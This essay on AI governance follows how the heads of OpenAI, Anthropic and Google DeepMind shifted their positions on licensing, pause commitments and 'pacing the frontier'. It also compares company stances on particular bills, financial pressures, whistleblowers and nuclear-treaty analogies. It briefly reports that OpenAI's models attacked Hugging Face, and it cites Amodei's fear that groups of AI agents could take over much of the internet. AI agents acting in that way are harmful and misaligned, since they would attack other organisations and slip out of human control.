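In February 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He suggested a new agency that would license the most capable systems and withdraw the licence of any company that broke its safety standards.

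Two years later, on 8 May 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for the American lead in AI. That March, OpenAI had asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government.

He changed direction again after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare. OpenAI also stopped training for two weeks, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 9 September Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), writing that the prospect of AI speeding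 up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to back some of them. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further, arguing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities, but the politics had changed too. Altman proposed licences when senators were alarmed about AI, opposed them when Washington was preoccupied with China, and asked for binding rules once the public was worried and several bills were on the way. His record looks more like a vote-seeking politician's than a believer's, though he may well believe what he wrote in 2015. Advocates can work with a leader like this as long as the political pressure lasts.

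His present position is also milder than the one he took in 2023. Lehane wants common tests, independent assessments and incident reports, and he wants governments to set shared safety thresholds for when development should slow or stop, but he did not ask for a licence. In June OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal law, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator in that plan cannot block a model's deployment.

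### Amodei and the pause commitment

Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. In July 2023 he warned the Senate that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. That September Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of "if-then" promises to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not meet the required safeguards before its models reached the next level.

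Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. In a post about the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests had not produced clear answers. The company's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. The federal government had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards also seemed impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND had found that protecting a model from the most capable foreign intelligence services was "currently not possible" and would probably need the government's help.

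The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. Semafor reported that one executive told Time it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic had considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it could always comply, and it deserves some credit for changing the policy openly instead. But it made the change before it reached the levels at which the promise would have been hard to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says the commitments the company abandoned include one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Rivals were already racing in 2023, so Anthropic could have foreseen that their behaviour would give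 it a reason to break the promise.

Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI was now speeding up AI development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of AI agents could misbehave together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

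Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The essay, published on 30 November, proposes a law with required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a way to pace the frontier. Amodei also announced that Anthropic was postponing the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

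Amodei is therefore an ally of people who want AI regulated and an opponent of those, such as PauseAI, who want a moratorium. He has also done a little more than his company's policy now requires. A six-week delay costs a lot of money, but Anthropic chose its length and can end it at any time.

### Hassabis inside Google

Hassabis has changed his public position less. In October 2023 he said the world should treat the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. In July 2026 he proposed an American standards body that would examine frontier models before release and could slow the whole industry if necessary, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). FINRA is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Companies would fund the AI standards body and technical experts would staff it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's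 *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026). On 1 December he backed the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and called AI regulation and governance "very important", the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).

Google's conduct has been less consistent. When it bought DeepMind in 2014, it accepted a condition that nobody would use the laboratory's technology for military purposes. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. The next month it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, several weeks before publishing a detailed safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by PauseAI that accused the company of breaking its promises from the Seoul summit. Google said it was keeping those promises.

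Hassabis also has less formal power than the other two. He runs a division of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, has its own chief executive and shareholders. He might not be able to make Google stop even if he wanted to.

### Company positions on particular laws

An AI company's position on a bill is a better test of whether its leader is an ally than the leader's warnings about extinction. A leader can make such warnings without giving anything up, but a bill has clauses that the company must accept or oppose.

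| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047 (2024)** | Opposed it and said Congress should set the rules | Asked for amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it |
| **SB 53 (2025)** | Asked California to accept federal or European commitments instead; now says it supported the law | Endorsed it before it passed | Did not endorse it; a trade group it backs opposed it |
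| **RAISE Act (2025)** | Welcomed the weakened final version | Worried that the draft was too broad, then welcomed the final version | No prominent public position |
| **Federal law (2026)** | Mandatory testing and assessment, by evaluators who cannot block a release | Government power to block a release, embedded evaluators and a speed limit | Hassabis wants an industry-funded body to examine models before release |

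Lehane's statement that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 overstates the company's support. In August 2025, while the legislature was considering the bill, he wrote to Governor Newsom asking that California treat companies as compliant if they had signed federal or European agreements. OpenAI spoke well of SB 53 after Newsom signed it. Lehane also lists the RAISE Act, but Brockman was one of the largest donors to the super PAC that had campaigned against the law's author months earlier. Brockman gave as an individual, but legislators considering a similar bill are unlikely to care much about the distinction between his donation and OpenAI's policy.

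Anthropic has the best record of the three, although it was less supportive of the most demanding bills. It was lukewarm about SB 1047 but enthusiastic about the much weaker SB 53. Its 2026 proposals are a real change. In June it and Amodei published a plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the plan to the way the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. Under the plan, the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. In his November essay, Amodei also opposed broad preemption of state laws and any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026) criticises much of that essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but strongly agrees with Amodei on both points.

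Together, these demands are closer to the SAFE AI Act than to the revised FRONTIER Act, which would set no binding federal standards. Anthropic can best show that it means them by continuing to support limits on capability growth once a committee starts drafting specific numbers.

### Money and the reason not to stop alone

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing of 2 November. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. In late November, the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year. A year earlier, Altman had spoken of spending $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, a plan OpenAI later scaled back. Alphabet can pay for AI from its advertising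 business, but in February 2026 it too expected to invest at least $175 billion that year.

A company with such bills needs its sales to keep growing, and it will find reasons to think its next model is safe enough. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they called for regulation in September (The Star, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A limit on the pace of AI development might help whichever company is ahead when it takes effect. Karpf is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks it is a poor reason to trust him with the decision.

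A company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to stop alone. Suppose two companies each score the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If its rival slows down, a company gets 4 by racing, because it wins the market, and 3 by slowing down too. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing scores higher either way, so both race. Each then gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both slowed down, because the danger is greater and neither gains an advantage. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law that made both slow down would leave both better off, so a company can consistently race while lobbying for one.

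However, these scores assume that each company would rather win than see everyone slow down. Someone who really fears extinction should prefer the joint slowdown. If a joint slowdown scores 4 and racing alone scores 3, a company will slow down once it is confident that its rival is doing so, so it needs proof of what the rival is doing more than it needs a law. Anthropic describes its preferences this way. According to Lawfare, it expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company that means this should be eager to let outsiders check its work.

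Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but it limited what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to say when the company had removed something. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might have helped competitors. That commercial worry is reasonable, though the removals mean that rivals deciding whether to slow down would have to rely largely on METR's word.

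American competition law is another obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way for companies to act separately. Each company would adopt the same limits, based partly on "pretraining loss", and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model.

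Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. The exchange is promising because laboratories rarely share such data, but it does not require either company to slow down.

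The argument from competition also has a weakness, which Amodei partly concedes when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a leading company makes its rivals go faster, it would do some good by slowing down on its own, so the choice is less hopeless than the prisoner's dilemma suggests. Mowshowitz likewise objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices.

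### What advocates gain from cooperation

AI companies have information that legislators need. In his December post, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Biden's executive order and SB 53 both used that threshold to identify the most powerful models. A federal law with the same threshold could miss some of the models it was meant to cover. Outsiders had no good way to find this out, because public estimates of Anthropic's computing had typically been too high.

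A company's support also makes it harder for opponents to call a rule impossible. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of its own, and that these policies helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and European rules. Wiener could require companies to publish safety frameworks partly because several already did. But a law based on existing practice will not require much more than companies already do.

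Company heads can also act before a law exists. OpenAI's two-week halt and Anthropic's six-week delay needed neither a vote in Congress nor Trump's approval. Both were short, but no American law then in force would have required them.

### What it can cost them

Companies that help write rules tend to prefer ones they can already meet. In its June blueprint, OpenAI proposed building the federal law on SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Those laws are a sensible place to start, but governors removed the bans on dangerous releases from New York's and California's. Because OpenAI and Anthropic disagree over blocking a deployment, advocates can quote one company against the other.

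Using one company against another has risks. Encode, a sponsor of SB 1047, filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over the company's plan to become a more conventional business. In August 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, asking for his communications about SB 53, among other things. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Calvin saw the subpoena as an attempt to intimidate a small organisation during a fight over a bill. Encode had its own reasons for filing the brief, but siding with Musk gave OpenAI an excuse to treat it as a competitor's agent.

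Money and jobs create less visible ties. Open Philanthropy, which later funded RAND, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. He later joined Anthropic, where he argued for dropping the firm commitments in its safety policy. Karnofsky has explained his reasons at length and may be right. But a young researcher who hopes for a grant or a job from people in this circle has a reason to soften or withhold criticism of Anthropic, and nobody can count how many criticisms go unpublished.

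### Employees and whistleblowers

Employees can help in ways their bosses cannot or will not. They know what a company has left out of its public reports, and they are expensive to replace. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, a few dozen engineers can put pressure on a company that would ignore a protest march.

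In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company, refused anyway. Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. California's SB 53 later gave legal protection to some employees who raise such concerns.

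But most employees are not dissidents. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. They may simply have thought the board was wrong, since it barely explained its decision. Either way, their threat gave Altman more power than the board that was supposed to supervise him.

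The largest public appeal by employees came on 28 July 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures by the next day. Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki were among the signatories, so signing put employees at their companies in little conflict with their leaders. The letter asked for the means to slow down in case they were needed, so people could support it while disagreeing about whether a slowdown was already necessary. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thought it was. He compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for a coordinated slowdown.

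A whistleblower usually gives up more than a signatory does and offers legislators something more useful, such as a document or a date. But most can do this only once, because they lose their access when they leave.

### Why a company head is not a Reagan or a Gorbachev

Reagan and Gorbachev commanded nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, so when they agreed to scrap a class of missiles, no third country could take their place. Amodei can bind only Anthropic. If he halted its AI work, his customers could move to OpenAI or Google, and so could many of his engineers. In June, OpenAI similarly said that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but it is true that one company cannot set the pace alone.

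Company heads more closely resemble Andrei Sakharov, who objected to Khrushchev's tests but kept building bombs. Unlike Sakharov, Amodei and Altman can halt their own programmes.

Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests, which lasted more than a year and a half, is the closest parallel in the antinuclear record to an AI company slowing down alone. But the Soviet Union kept thousands of working warheads throughout, so it could wait. A company that stopped training for that long might have no competitive product left.

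A company can also withdraw a promise more easily than a government can leave a treaty. Leaving the INF Treaty required six months' notice, whereas Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause by publishing a new version of its own policy. Advocates who win a promise from a company head therefore still need a government to make it binding on that company and its rivals.
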